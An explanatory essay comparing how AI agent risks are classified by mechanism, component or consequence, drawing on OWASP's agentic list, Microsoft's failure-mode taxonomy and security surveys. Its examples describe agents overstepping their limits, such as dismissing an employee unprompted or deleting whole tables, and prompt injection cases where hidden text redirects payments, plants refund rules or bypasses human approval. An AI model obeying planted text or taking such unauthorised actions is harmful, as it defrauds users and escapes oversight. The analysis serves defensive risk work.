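# Classifying AI agent risks by mechanism, component or consequence

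## What a risk category can name

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, files, websites or other software. Most current agents are built around a large language model, which reads a request, makes a plan, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result and picks the next step. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about models that monitor agents, describes agents by their planning, their tool use and the length of their tasks. A chatbot without tools can do harm only through what it writes, but an agent can also do harm through a step in the middle of its work, and its last message to the user may still look fine.

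People who build, test or regulate AI agents keep lists of what can go wrong. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies at 74 or more. They differ in length, vocabulary and the kind of thing a category names. "Prompt injection" (instructions planted in text that an agent reads, so that it serves someone other than its user) names a way for things to go wrong, "memory" names a part of the system, and "financial loss" names a harm. A single event could belong under all three.

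Many risk lists mix different kinds of category. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who audit AI systems professionally, criticize catalogues that put "dataset bias" (a mechanism), "discriminatory outcomes" (a harm) and "lack of team diversity" (a root cause) on one level. They object that an auditor has to decide what to measure, where to probe for it and what repair to recommend, and a mixed list doesn't show which entry helps with which decision.

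### From risk source to consequence

A hypothetical case shows how the kinds connect. An office agent handles a firm's invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with an instruction in white text on a white background to pay a different bank account, and the agent pays that account.

The *risk source* is where the danger enters, in this case outside content. The danger then passes through one or more *components*, the parts of the agent system. Here, the document reader passes on the invisible line, the model treats it as an instruction, and the payment tool carries it out. The *mechanism* is how the danger turns into unsafe behaviour, in this case prompt injection. The *failure mode* is the specific thing the agent does wrong, which here is paying an unfamiliar account without asking anyone. The *system effect* is the technical result, a completed transfer to the wrong account. The *consequence*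 is the harm to people, organisations or society, in this case the firm's financial loss.

The system effect can occur without the consequence. If the bank reverses the transfer within the hour, the system effect has still occurred, but the firm has lost almost nothing.

Case A is the invoice fraud. In case B, which involves no attacker, an employee asks the same agent to pay a contractor, but the address book lists two people with the contractor's name and the agent pays the wrong one. In case C, hidden text in a document makes the agent email customer records to a stranger.

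| | Case A: invoice fraud | Case B: wrong namesake | Case C: data leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Outside content | Ambiguous request, or the model itself | Outside content |
| Mechanism | Prompt injection | Ordinary error: a wrong match between name and person | Prompt injection |
| Failure mode | Pays an unfamiliar account without confirmation | Pays without checking which person the user meant | Sends records to an outsider |
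| Components | Document reader, model, payment tool | Address book, model, payment tool | Document reader, model, customer database, email tool |
| System effect | Transfer to the wrong account | Transfer to the wrong account | Disclosure of data |
| Consequence | Lost money | Lost money | Loss of customers' privacy |

Sorting by mechanism groups A with C, which suits an engineer who wants to stop agents from obeying planted text. A finance director may at first care little whether theft or a mix-up between matching names emptied the account, so sorting by consequence, which groups A with B, suits them better. *ATBench* (2026), a test set of agent task records, supports sorting by consequence because its definition of real-world harm allows the same outcomes to result from hostile manipulation, innocent user error or a failure inside the model.

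Analysts can sort the cases by component only after they decide which component counts. If they file each case under the part where the problem entered, A and C go under the document reader and B under the address book. If they file by the part that acted on the world, A and B go under the payment tool and C under the email tool. If they file by the part that made the bad decision, all three go under the model. A component list can therefore reproduce either of the other groupings, or neither, depending on a filing rule that its users may never have written down.

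Case B is hard to place if agent risk is treated as a branch of security. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of failures and remedies, describes how hallucination, a familiar weakness of language models, becomes an agent problem when it leads to an incorrect tool call that influences later steps. After paying the wrong contractor, for instance, the agent might mark the invoice as settled and treat the right contractor's reminder as a duplicate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies breakdowns between agents and the people they work for, observes that research communities locate failures in different places. Some look at the system's planning or tool selection, and others at the coordination among several agents. Human factors researchers study how people lose track of what an automated system is doing. From that perspective, the failure in case B lies partly between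 the employee, who thought a name was enough, and the agent, which didn't ask for clarification.

### Two meanings of "impact"

Risk documents often have a column headed "impact", which can mean an effect on the system or harm to people. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a US military standard for tracing what equipment failures lead to, already used the word in both senses. Its opening paragraph covers the impact of a failure on mission success and personnel safety, among other things, while its definition of a failure mode mentions only the impact on equipment operation. The standard also uses one severity scale for injury, property damage and system damage.

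Newer schemes have kept some of this. The list of real-world harms in *AgentDoG* includes security and system integrity alongside monetary loss and danger to health. Yet a weakened account setting is a state of a computer. It may lead to a theft, or an administrator may notice and fix it. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) follows the OECD in defining a risk as the chance of harm and a harm as a risk that has caused damage. These definitions help distinguish a possibility from an event, but they leave open whether damage to a machine counts as harm.

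This confusion can lead to double counting. If a firm records "unauthorised transfer" and "lost money" as separate impacts, it counts Case A twice and overstates how much went wrong.

### Older ways of sorting failures

Engineers had to sort failures long before there were agents, and the methods they settled on start from different ends of the chain.

Failure mode and effects analysis works forward from faults. The analyst takes a component, lists the ways it can fail and asks how each failure would affect the component, the next larger assembly and the whole system. An extended version also ranks the failures by likelihood and severity, and it dates to a US military procedure of 1949, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)*.

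A worked example in Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a NASA manual, shows why the separate failure modes matter. Two amplifiers work in parallel, and each has a failure probability of 1 in 1,000. If every failure brought the system down, the chance of losing it would be about 2 in 1,000. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which do no harm on their own because the other amplifier carries on. Another 5% are short circuits, which are always fatal to the system, and the analyst cautiously treats the remaining 5% as fatal too. That leaves four fatal contributions, two for each amplifier:

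4 × (0.05 × 0.001) = 0.0002

The estimate falls to 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the first figure. The method covers only one fault at a time, so the calculation omits the case of two open circuits, which together would silence the system. Anyone borrowing the method for agents should also note that the Department of Defense explicitly said its standard did not apply to software.

A fault tree runs the other way. The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works back to its causes, joining them with OR gates (any one cause will do) and AND gates (all of them must occur together). For the office agent, the top event might be "money reaches an account that the firm did not mean to pay". Two combinations lead there:

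- planted text reaches the model, the model obeys it, and nobody confirms the payment;
- two payees share a name, the agent picks the wrong one, and nobody confirms the payment.

Reliability engineers call such a combination a minimal cut set, because removing any one event from it blocks that route to the top event. Cases A and B are now in one tree, with the missing confirmation in both branches. Case C is absent because a fault tree contains only what leads to its own top event, and a data leak needs another tree. The choice of top events therefore determines what the analysis can find. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that three trees, including one for accidental motor ignition, were enough for an overview of the Minuteman missile. They still recommend searching both backward and forward, since the backward search keeps the analysis on the outcome that matters and the forward search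 is better at finding scenarios nobody had thought of.

The same handbook warns that whether something counts as a mechanism, a failure mode or an effect depends on whose job one is considering. In a fuel system, "valve unable to open" is a failure mode of the valve, an effect of a failed actuator (the part that moves the valve), and a mechanism by which the larger subsystem fails. Similarly, when an AI agent makes payments, "the payment order contains the wrong account number" is an effect for the engineer who maintains the address book, a failure mode for the team that builds the agent, and a mechanism for the accountant tracing the missing money. Two lists can therefore differ on what counts as a mechanism simply because their makers were considering different systems.

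Computer security contributed STRIDE, a method from Microsoft that lists threats by the security property they violate. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, in *Threat Modeling*, a magazine article of 2006, give the six pairs:

| Threat | Property it violates |
|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone or something else) | Authentication |
| Tampering | Integrity |
| Repudiation (plausibly denying an action) | Non-repudiation |
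| Information disclosure | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation |

The analyst draws a diagram of the system and goes through it part by part. A running process is open to all six threats, while a data store is open only to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Microsoft had earlier asked its trainees just to brainstorm, and found that they did better with some structure. Case C fits easily under information disclosure. Case A is either tampering or elevation of privilege, depending on how one draws the diagram. Case B hardly comes up because the method has the analyst ask what an intruder could do, although a payment to the wrong person is plainly a failure of integrity. Another limit, which Hernan and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody can yet show that parts which are safe individually stay safe when joined.

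In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997) used data from an intrusion experiment to classify each intrusion by both its technique and its result. They introduced the word "dimension" for each basis of classification. Using separate dimensions matters for much of the later work on agents. It allows Cases A and C to be classified as sharing a technique but differing in result, without having to decide which kind of similarity should define the category.

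A year later, Howard and Longstaff (1998), in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*, extended the idea to a sequence of seven elements: attacker, tool, vulnerability, action, target, unauthorised result and objective. They distinguished the unauthorised result, such as disclosure or corruption of information, from the objective, such as financial gain. This is close to the distinction between system effect and consequence, except that an objective is what the attacker wanted, not what the victim lost. Their definition of an attack also requires intent, so the scheme excludes case B.

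### What makes a classification good

The usual tests of a classification are whether its categories overlap, whether they cover every case, and whether different people apply them the same way. Howard and Longstaff, drawing on a 1994 textbook by Edward Amoroso, split the last test into two, requiring that categories be unambiguous and that repeated use give the same answer. They added that a classification should be generally acceptable and useful, and they expected any real one to fall short on at least one of these requirements.

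A *flat list* puts all its categories at the same level, whatever kind of thing each one names. Its most common fault is overlap. Howard and Longstaff examined a list of 24 attack terms that had separate entries for viruses and logic bombs, though a virus may contain a logic bomb. Better definitions would not have fixed the problem, because real attackers combine methods and one attack would still need several labels. Howard and Longstaff's own list of tools also had overlapping categories, since a toolkit contains scripts and a script contains commands, so they adopted a rule of recording only the most sophisticated tool in use. The rule makes the categories exclusive in practice, but it discards information about everything else the attacker did.

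A classification can easily cover every risk on paper, either with an "other" category or with a few very broad headings. Corruption, leakage and denial of service cover most attacks with little overlap, but Howard and Longstaff judged that such a coarse division offers little insight. Longer lists are more informative, but their categories are harder to keep separate.

Agreement between people is the hardest test for categories of agent risk to meet. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a successor to the monitoring work from Shanghai, has fourteen failure modes. Case B could go under "unconfirmed or over-privileged action", "incorrect tool parameters" or "flawed planning or reasoning", and two careful people could choose differently without either making a mistake. Specialists can be inconsistent too. *AgentDoG*, which classifies risks separately by source, failure mode and harm, criticises flat lists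 for treating prompt injection and unauthorised access as the same kind of thing. Yet it treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a way the agent behaves in the next section.

Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o assign risks to the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of risks from published frameworks. In 83% of cases, its choice matched the label that the repository's makers had given by hand. This figure compares a model with one set of human labels, so it does not show how often two people would agree. The mismatches are more instructive than the rate, because many turned out on inspection to come from overlap between the categories rather than from errors. One disputed entry concerned an ideal system that somebody uses for a purpose its creators never intended. The human coders had filed it under system failures, while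 the model classified it as malicious use.

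## Listing risks by mechanism

Security specialists usually sort risks by mechanism, because their job is to block particular ways of making a system misbehave. To build a list, a group of experts collects attacks and failures they have seen or expect, names each one and debates which to include. OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a nonprofit-led community that publishes free security guidance, made a list for AI agents this way. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, made another, though neither list is sorted strictly by mechanism.

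### OWASP's ten entries for agents

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after more than a year of research and review with over 100 contributors. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario introduced the list in a post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They describe the entries as responses to things that had already happened and insist that none of the risks is theoretical, but they name an incident for only six of the ten. One of their examples is EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant silently leak data.

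The descriptions in the table follow *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, a product post from Microsoft, whose red team helped review the list. The right-hand column is an independent interpretation. OWASP does not sort its entries this way, and some of the labels are debatable.

| Entry | What it covers | What the name picks out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or poisoned content change the agent's goal or plan | Technique, named after its result |
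| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools harmfully, because of unsafe combinations, unclear instructions or doctored tool results | Failure mode |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits credentials or trust that the agent has inherited | Technique |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Outside agents, tools, plugins or update channels arrive already tampered with | Component |
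| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls runs in ways nobody intended | System effect |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored information skews later decisions | Technique, aimed at a component |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Weak checks let someone fake, intercept or alter messages between agents | Component |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows | System effect |
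| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | Someone uses a person's trust in the agent to obtain approvals or secrets | Technique, aimed at a person |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or falls under hostile control, and acts beyond its remit | Kind of actor |

On this reading, four entries name techniques, two name components and two name system effects. Tool misuse is a failure mode, and a rogue agent is a kind of actor. No entry names a consequence such as lost money.

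This mixture makes real events hard to classify. Snyk's *Cascading Failures*, a training lesson on the eighth entry, explains that the first fault may be a hallucinated decision, a poisoned memory, a malicious prompt or a corrupted tool response. The way the fault spreads defines the entry. Most of the other entries could therefore be the first stage of a cascading failure, and an analyst who gives each event a single label must choose between labelling how it began and how far it spread.

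Summaries of the OWASP list also draw the boundaries between entries differently. Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, reserves the tenth entry, rogue agents, for misbehaviour that develops without an attacker. Microsoft's summary of the same entry includes compromised agents. An agent that a hostile message has turned against its owner is therefore "rogue" under Microsoft's summary but a case of goal hijack under Indusface's guide.

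Cases A and C from the invoice office fit under goal hijack. Both also end in tool misuse, since the agent pays or emails with a tool it had permission to use. The list covers Case B, the payment to the wrong namesake, only because its description of tool misuse mentions ambiguous instructions.

### Ranking a cause beside its effect

OWASP also keeps an older list for applications built on language models, and published its latest edition in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's analysis, the language-model list covers models that serve as one part of an application, while the agentic list covers models that take actions, call tools and keep memory between sessions.

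The language-model list is ranked, and SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or freedom than the job needs)
4. Supply chain
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (leaks of instructions and other material that the model sees but users do not)
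9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the technology that retrieves documents for the model)
10. Improper output handling

The first-ranked risk, prompt injection, is a technique, and the second, disclosure of sensitive information, is a system effect. In case C, the technique produces the effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) describes prompt injection as a route to several kinds of damage, including disclosure of sensitive information. Ranking the two therefore means comparing a cause with one of its possible effects.

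The problem became more visible in 2026 because OWASP checked its experts' vote against a record of incidents for the first time. According to Invicti, the record held 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and the record one-quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone.

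OWASP's explanation is that security teams work so hard to stop injection that few clean successes reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would look the same if successful attacks were simply rare. Filing habits could also affect the count. An analyst who files a case like C under what leaked adds to the count for disclosure but not to the one for injection. Any tally over a list that mixes causes with effects has this problem, however many incidents it includes.

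### Microsoft's first version

Microsoft's list has a longer documented history, so readers can see why entries are added and removed. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published the first version, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, in April 2025. They called their method a failure mode and effects analysis, after the older engineering technique. They interviewed outside practitioners building agents, worked through possible failures with teams across Microsoft, and tested and reviewed existing systems. They also tried to anticipate future systems.

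The result was 27 failure modes in a grid:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4 modes, such as an organisation losing knowledge because agents do the work | 6 modes, such as a malicious agent impersonating a trusted one |
| Existing | 7 modes, such as misinterpretation of instructions | 10 modes, such as memory poisoning |

The columns sort failures by result into security failures, which compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and safety failures, which typically harm users or society. The rows sort them by history into "novel" modes, which occur only in agentic systems, and "existing" modes, which also occur in other generative AI but matter more once an agent can act. Most of the entries in the grid are mechanisms.

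Some entries fit this arrangement poorly. Bryan and colleagues classify excessive agency as a security risk, yet their example involves no intruder. A manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee without consulting anyone.

Microsoft said the taxonomy continues earlier work that led to MITRE ATLAS, another catalogue of attack techniques. It also called the taxonomy a first version and promised to update it.

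### What changed after a year of attacks

The second version came out in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the revision to four developments, including twelve months of red teaming against deployed agents. The first version was mostly a forecast, and the red teaming confirmed some of its predictions and falsified others. Microsoft's announcement does not identify the predictions that failed, which would help readers judge how far to trust the remaining forecasts. One prediction that held up was human-in-the-loop bypass, which means getting round a step where a person has to approve an action. The red team exploited it more consistently than any other failure mode.

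The other three developments were changes in the technology. Open-source agent frameworks spread faster than security specialists could examine them. Microsoft's example is OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, whose users created more than 2,100 agents within 48 hours. An audit soon found 512 vulnerabilities in it, and its plugin marketplace contained 336 malicious plugins. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) became the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software appeared in 2025. Agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, also moved from research into ordinary use. These figures measure how exposed the systems were and are only weak evidence of how much harm anyone suffered.

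Microsoft added seven failure modes. Three of them follow closely from the new technology:

- *Agentic supply chain compromise* occurs when a plugin, prompt template or other outside part carries harmful instructions in ordinary language. A scanner that looks for malicious code may find nothing, because there is none.
- *MCP and plugin abuse* exploits the way agents connect to tools. For instance, one malicious tool server can override the behaviour of servers that the agent rightly trusts.
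- A *visual attack on a computer-use agent* hides instructions in what the agent sees on a screen, perhaps in text too small for a person to read.

The remaining four concern the way agents reason, remember and deal with one another:

- *Inter-agent trust escalation* begins with a compromised agent that claims a false identity or exaggerates its permissions. The agent that hands out the work accepts the claim without checking it.
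- *Session context contamination* occurs when an attacker introduces information early in a long session and so biases later steps, without any one step setting off a safeguard.
- *Capability or architecture disclosure* means that an agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a person. An attacker can then plan the next move with much less guesswork.
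- *Goal hijacking* redirects what the agent is trying to achieve, through instructions that look like part of its legitimate task.

Several of these risks overlap with one another or with older entries. A poisoned tool description from a public registry counts as both supply chain compromise and plugin abuse. A visual attack is often prompt injection delivered through an image instead of plain text.

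OWASP made a change that resembles one of Microsoft's additions. Its 2026 language-model list renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and, as Invicti notes, widened it to include the descriptions of an agent's tools. The two organisations learn from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that such leaks matter than agreement between independent lists would be. Pete Bryan, who led Microsoft's first taxonomy, also sat on the expert review board for OWASP's agentic work, and Bryan and colleagues list an OWASP threat guide among their influences.

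### Why goal hijacking became a separate entry

In the first version, "agent compromise" meant that an attacker had broken through an existing agent's guardrails and either given it new instructions or replaced its model with one the attacker controlled. In Bryan and colleagues' example, an attacker's prompt makes an agent reject all later requests, so the next legitimate user is refused.

Goal hijacking can be much less conspicuous. Suppose the office agent has to compare three suppliers and recommend the best value. One supplier's brochure contains a sentence, written to look like company policy, that defines "best value" as the fastest delivery. The agent adopts this definition and recommends the wrong supplier, even though it compares them carefully, breaks no rule and uses no forbidden tool. It is now working towards somebody else's goal, although nobody has taken it over in the sense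 of the first version.

Microsoft says it split the old entry because it did not sufficiently distinguish the mechanism of compromise from the attacker's objective of redirecting the goal. The distinction is sound, but Microsoft put the objective in the same list as the mechanisms, whereas Howard and Longstaff had kept objectives separate. Case A now fits both prompt injection, which is how the fraudster got in, and goal hijacking, which is what the fraudster wanted. OWASP kept both in one entry, "agent goal hijack", which covers the injected instructions as well as the changed goal. A team that converts its records from one list to the other will have to reread its cases, because matching the names is not enough.

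### From entry to test to repair

Despite this untidiness, a mechanism list is useful to people who build and test agents. Microsoft recommends that they check whether each failure mode can occur in their own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. A tester can work out roughly what to try from a mechanism such as "visual attack", but not from a consequence such as "financial loss". For a visual attack, the tester can put hidden text on a test page, send the agent to read it and see whether the agent obeys.

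The entry also narrows the choice of fixes. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, for excessive agency, OWASP advises cutting back the tools and what they may do. Microsoft's product post links controls in Copilot Studio to numbered OWASP entries. For example, it says that restricting agents to predefined actions addresses unexpected code execution, unsafe tool use and uncontrolled outside components. Microsoft sells the product, and the post does not measure how well the controls work, but an engineer can at least check each claimed link. One control can address several entries, so the ten entries do not need ten separate fixes.

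This advantage applies mainly to entries that name a technique or a weak component. A tester can check for insecure communication between agents by sending a forged message. Testing for cascading failures requires first choosing a fault to start the cascade, which the entry doesn't specify. The "Rogue agents" entry is even less useful for designing a test, because no particular input is supposed to produce a rogue agent.

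### Severity, innocent error and many routes to one harm

Knowing the mechanism reveals little about how bad the result will be. Bryan and colleagues' entry on agents that put their objective ahead of safety gives two scenarios. In one, an agent that must add records to a nearly full database deletes all the old records to make room. In the other, an agent running a laboratory experiment produces a harmful substance while people are in the room. The failure mode is the same, but the first firm may need to restore data from backups, while people at the second may need emergency medical care.

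The taxonomy has a field for effects, but the effects listed often don't distinguish one entry from another. All six novel security failure modes have the same six effects listed: misalignment, abuse of the agent's actions, harm to users, loss of trust, bad decisions and denial of service. The text adds that impersonating an agent will probably do less damage than compromising one. Unlike the extended version of failure mode and effects analysis, the taxonomy does not score likelihood or severity.

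A list of mechanisms can also include harm without an attacker. Case B, in which a payment goes to the wrong person of the same name, clearly fits under "misinterpretation of instructions" in Microsoft's first version. In the similar example given there, a user discussing one record in a table tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

The second version, however, shows how the source of evidence can bias a list. All seven additions are about what an adversary could do. An innocent question might trigger capability disclosure, but even this risk matters to Microsoft mainly because an attacker could use the answer. The additions drew on a year of red teaming, which would turn up few honest mix-ups like case B.

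OWASP's data suggest a similar blind spot among security experts. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that a person or system then acts on, ranked near the bottom of the experts' vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti calls this the widest gap on the list. The entry rose only from ninth place to seventh because OWASP gave the incident record little weight. Hallucinations and ambiguous prompts are among the causes of misinformation, so much of it needs no attacker. Attackers can cause it too, so the gap doesn't measure innocent error alone, but it does suggest that a firm relying on expert opinion about attacks will underestimate ordinary mistakes.

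A mechanism list also scatters the routes to a single harm. A count of the sample scenarios in Microsoft's first version finds that, for eight of the 27 failure modes, data reach somebody who should not have them:

| Failure mode | How the data get out in the example | Attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent injection | A planted agent answers a specially worded question | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | A stored instruction copies emails to an outsider | Yes |
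| Prompt injection | A planted document tells the agent to send files away | Yes |
| Tool compromise | A tampered plugin sends documents to the wrong address | Yes |
| Incorrect permissions | The agent returns raw personnel data with its summary | Yes |
| Insufficient isolation | Generated code reaches a database it should not reach | Yes |
| Loss of data provenance | Labels marking data as classified disappear between agents | No |
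| Uninformative request for consent | The user approves an email without seeing who will receive it | No |

To estimate how likely a leak is, a data protection officer would have to collect all eight rows from both the safety and the security columns. A fault tree would group the same eight under one top event. Even if the firm stopped every prompt injection, at least the last two routes would remain open. The list contains that information, but its arrangement doesn't make it easy to see.

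### Whether frequent revision is a defect

Microsoft revised its taxonomy after fourteen months, and OWASP renumbers its language-model list with each edition, which makes records from different years harder to compare. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and means misinformation in the 2026 edition, so a test report that cites the code without the year is ambiguous. Cases that a team labelled as agent compromise in 2025 may now belong under goal hijacking, so a rise in goal hijacking from one year to the next could come entirely from relabelling. OWASP has partly addressed the problem by comparing its list with fixed versions of nine other frameworks.

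Microsoft answers that the taxonomy is a "threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and will grow as agents gain new abilities. This is convincing for a designer, because a list of attack techniques unchanged since April 2025 would have no dedicated entry for attacks through a screen, and a designer who relied on it might overlook them. Other kinds of lists can stay unchanged for longer. STRIDE's six threats still apply to agents twenty years after the magazine article on them, because a threat such as loss of confidentiality doesn't depend on the technique that causes it.

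The answer is less convincing for people who compare results over time, and Microsoft's own advice is inconsistent. In the same announcement, Microsoft tells red teams that they must cover the seven new categories. Once a category is mandatory, teams will tick it off and managers will ask for the percentage complete, whatever the document is called.

The reasons for revision also differ by entry. Microsoft added attacks through a screen because agents had begun to use screens widely, and a list of mechanisms is meant to grow in this way. Attackers could already redirect an agent's goal when the first version appeared, but Microsoft added goal hijacking later because the old entry had combined how an attack works with what it is for. A longer list can have separate entries for method and purpose, but a case that involves both will still fit under two entries.

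## Listing risks by system component

To list risks by component, an analyst first draws every part of the system, adds arrows for what passes between them and marks the *trust boundaries*, where one part relies on something it receives from another. The analyst then goes through the parts one by one, as in STRIDE, and asks how each could fail or how someone could abuse it.

For the invoice office, the drawing would show the model, its standing instructions, its memory, the document reader, the address book, and the payment and email tools. A trust boundary lies between the document reader and the model, because the model acts on text that any supplier could have written.

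Sorting risks by component helps people decide where to put a defence. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) discusses three attacks that all count as prompt injection in OWASP's list of language-model risks. The first adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request, which bypasses the model's safety training. The second plants a few documents in the agent's knowledge base, and the third makes one agent pass a harmful instruction on to its peers. Retraining the model may help against the first attack, but it doesn't remove the documents planted in the second.

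### Seven layers and four time classes

Chu divides an agent system into seven layers. Chu puts two parts in separate layers if monitoring one does not reveal an attack on the other and the defences suited to one do not suit the other.

| Layer | What it contains | What it takes on trust | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | The trained model | Its own training | A hidden backdoor in the model |
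| 2. Cognitive | Reasoning and planning during a task | Its own chain of reasoning | A false premise that distorts the plan |
| 3. Memory | Stored information and the means of retrieving it | Whatever it retrieves | Poisoned entries |
| 4. Tool execution | Calls to other software, and their results | Tool results, as facts about the world | Prompt injection through a document |
| 5. Coordination | Messages between agents | Other agents, according to their role or rank | A harmful instruction that spreads from agent to agent |
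| 6. Ecosystem | Plugins, software packages and model files from outside | That installed items are harmless | A tampered plugin |
| 7. Governance | Logs, oversight and accountability for all the other layers | That logs reflect what the agent was trying to do | Harm that nobody can trace to a cause |

Each threat also gets a time class, based on the gap between the arrival of the harmful material and the harm:

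- *Instantaneous* (T1): both happen within a single call to the model.
- *Session-persistent* (T2): the material stays in the conversation for several turns and takes effect before the session ends.
- *Cross-session cumulative* (T3): the material enters lasting memory in one session and takes effect in a later one.
- *Not bounded by sessions* (T4): this class has two branches. In *drift* (T4a), behaviour shifts gradually as the agent takes in skewed information. In a *dormant* attack (T4b), someone has hidden the harmful material in the model or another supplied part, where it waits for a trigger that may never come.

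Chu illustrates the cross-session class with a customer service agent. A customer sends a receipt with an instruction in microscopic print to remember that certain refunds above $500 need no checking. The agent stores the instruction and handles the request normally. Six weeks later, it retrieves the instruction and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. The log of each session looks routine, so an investigator has to compare the two logs to find the attack.

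Drift fits the scale poorly because it doesn't arrive at a specific moment from which to measure a gap. The time classes are still useful, because a designer who asks only what could go wrong during a session will miss the refund fraud.

Chu sorted 116 research papers into the 28 combinations of layer and time class, making 144 placements because some papers fit more than one. Only nine placements paired one of the top three layers with one of the two slowest time classes, and no test set in the survey covered those two classes at any layer. Chu did all the sorting alone and does not claim that any count is more precise than plus or minus one paper, but the imbalance is large enough that moving a few papers would not remove it.

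Chu also offers a proof that a defence that uses only one layer's data is useless against an attack confined to another layer. The proof assumes that the attack leaves no trace outside its own layer. The refund fraud doesn't meet this assumption because the planted memory leads to a tool call. A refund tool that required a person's approval above $500 could stop the fraud even if nobody inspected the memory.

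Cases A and C belong to the tool execution layer. Case B, the payment to someone with the same name as the intended recipient, has no obvious place. Most of the survey's entries are attacks, though it covers a few failures without an attacker, such as an agent that finds an unintended way to score well.

### From an element to a hazard

Ordinary errors have a clearer place in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, wrote for teams that oversee AI across an organisation. Their analysis starts from three kinds of element:

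- *components*: the model, tools, instructions and memory;
- *design*: how agents are connected, who may do what, and how people monitor the system;
- *capabilities*: thirteen things an agent may do on its own, such as searching the web, running code or making business transactions.

Khoo and colleagues include capabilities because many tools do the same job, and one tool can do several jobs. Separate rules for each tool would soon be out of date.

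Each entry in the risk register links an element to a failure mode and at least one hazard. A "failure mode" here is a broad type of cause: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Hazards fall into nine categories. Four concern the security of data, applications, networks, and identity and access. The other five are illegal activity, hateful or discriminatory content, other inappropriate content, danger to users, and false information.

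Khoo and colleagues follow the element "internet and search access" through the whole procedure for an imaginary research agent:

1. The agent can search the web, so the risks of that capability apply.
2. One of them is external manipulation, in which a malicious website plants instructions.
3. The possible hazards include all nine categories, because the planted instructions could ask for almost anything.
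4. The team scores the risk 4 out of 5 for impact and 5 out of 5 for likelihood. The company's thresholds are 3 and 4, so the risk stays on the list.
5. The team adopts controls: a filter that looks for injected instructions, a step that neutralises web content before it enters the prompt, and a structured search service in place of copying whole pages.
6. The team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

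The research agent starts with 38 applicable risks. Scoring reduces them to 10, which require 17 controls. Going by the register's numbering, three of the 10 belong to capabilities that this agent does not have, such as operating a computer through its screen, though the numbering may have changed between drafts. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

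For the invoice office, the relevant capability is "business transactions", and the register has an entry for unauthorised transactions. Case A fits that entry as external manipulation. Case B fits it as agent failure, if paying someone the user did not mean to pay counts as unauthorised. The right hazard is harder to find because none of the nine hazard categories mentions financial loss, although the entry's description does.

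### A rule that disappears in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task approaches the limit, the software around the model usually replaces the history with a summary, a step called *context compaction*. Suppose the finance manager tells the office agent at the start of the day to ask before paying any new account. After two hundred invoices, the software replaces the history with a summary that lists the remaining invoices but omits the manager's rule, so the agent pays the next new account without asking.

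An agent can lose its safety instructions when its memory is compacted into a summary. An analyst inspecting the memory can find this risk by asking what the memory discards in normal use, but an analyst working through a list of attacks will probably miss it because no attack is involved. OWASP's entry on memory concerns corrupted information, whereas here every sentence in the summary may be true. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) lists this loss under memory and notes that it needs no attacker.

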